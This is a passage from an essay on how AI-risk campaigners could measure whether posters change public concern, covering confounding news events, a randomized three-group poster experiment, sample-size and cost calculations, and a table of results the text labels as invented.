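It is hard to judge a poster by what happens after it goes up, because other events can change the response at the same time. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups are an example. Going by the figures in Formosa Deportiva, which srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* attributes to the Guardian, sign-ups rose from about 50 a week to 100 after the attack on Hugging Face, and then to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. If PauseAI had put up a new poster that Monday, it would have seen sign-ups rise almost sevenfold even if the poster had no effect.

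The effect of Coxon's warning is hard to isolate because PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the same week. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that handing out leaflets at a London Underground station had become easier than ever, with somebody coming up to talk every few minutes. Many wanted to talk about schoolchildren's thinking skills or sloppy work at the office, and he heard about "killing everyone" more from young people. A count of leaflets would not distinguish between these concerns. The supporter list of a Scottish countryside charity that opposes data centres grew from 400 to 4,000, which suggests that some of the public interest had little to do with extinction.

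Coxon's resignation post had no advertising agency behind it, yet it reached more people than any designed warning about AI is known to have reached. Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres helped it spread, but that anger was recent. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, there was no public backlash against AI that could help spread his warning, and opinion on data centres turned negative only in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. Luck may have mattered too, since something as trivial as when an algorithm promotes a post can cause it to spread widely. A campaign that copied Coxon's wording a month later might therefore get no more attention than Sharma did.

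In polling by David Shor that thezvi quotes, 64% of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime. Voters can believe in the threat and still choose a candidate because of rent or hospitals. A campaign needs to measure both belief and importance, because otherwise it can mistake belief for near-victory or low importance for disbelief.

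Shor also reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. A campaign that surveyed people before and after that week would have found a large apparent effect from almost any poster. Rank is also relative, so AI could fall down the list because a war had started, without anyone worrying less about AI.

### A fair test of two posters

A campaign can avoid this problem by showing different posters to different people in the same week. Suppose it wants to choose between a poster with a menacing robot and a plain one, both carrying the sentence "Some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone". A fair test could work like this:

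1. Recruit people who don't follow the debate about AI and assign them at random to three groups. One group sees the robot poster, another the plain poster, and a control group an unrelated poster, perhaps for a museum.
2. Show the poster for about five seconds among several others, so that nobody studies it as if for an exam.
3. Before mentioning AI, ask people to describe the posters in their own words. Then ask what the AI poster claimed, who was supposed to believe it, and whether it was advertising a film. Have somebody who doesn't know which version they saw mark the answers.
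4. Ask all three groups how worried they are about AI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether they want to write to a legislator. Give them a real form to do it with.
5. Repeat the questions about worry and likelihood four weeks later, and ask what they remember.

The marker should give full credit to someone who describes the claim accurately but thinks it is nonsense, because she has understood the poster. The control group is for the questions about concern. If Coxon's post had appeared halfway through the test, people in all three groups could have seen it, so the difference between groups would still show what the posters had added.

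The groups have to be large, because a poster probably has a small effect. Suppose 40% of the control group say they are worried that AI could kill everyone, and the campaign wants to be able to detect a rise to 43%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard values for these two choices are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of people needed in each group is:

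(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ (0.43 − 0.40)²

= 7.84 × 0.4851 ÷ 0.0009

≈ 4,200

The middle term reflects how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person. The last is the square of the difference, so detecting a small effect takes a much larger sample. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, the campaign would need only about 385 people per group. With 500 per group, it would have roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting the three-point rise, and would probably conclude that a useful poster had no effect.

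Three groups of 4,200 make about 12,600 people. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants, or about $1.57 each, so the first round would cost about $20,000 at that rate. The follow-up would add to this, and if three in ten people don't come back for it, the campaign needs to start with about 6,000 per group. The total cost is high for a small nonprofit but very small compared with the $8 million that the Future of Life Institute has spent on "Protect What's Human".

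Some invented results show why the extra questions are worth paying for:

| Result | Unrelated poster | Robot poster | Plain poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood it as a serious warning about AI | Not asked | 35% | 60% |
| Worried on the day | 40% | 45% | 43% |
| Worried four weeks later | 40% | 40% | 43% |

Far more people understood the plain poster than the robot poster, and only the plain poster's effect on worry lasted four weeks. A campaign that asked only about worry, and only on the day people saw the posters, would miss this and choose the robot poster.

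An online test can't show which poster makes a commuter look up, because the participants have agreed to look at a screen. To find out, the campaign would have to put the two posters in randomly chosen stations and interview people on their way out. It would need many stations as well as many commuters, since people who use the same station tend to live in similar places and earn similar wages. With only one station for each poster, a difference in the answers might come from the neighbourhoods rather than the posters.
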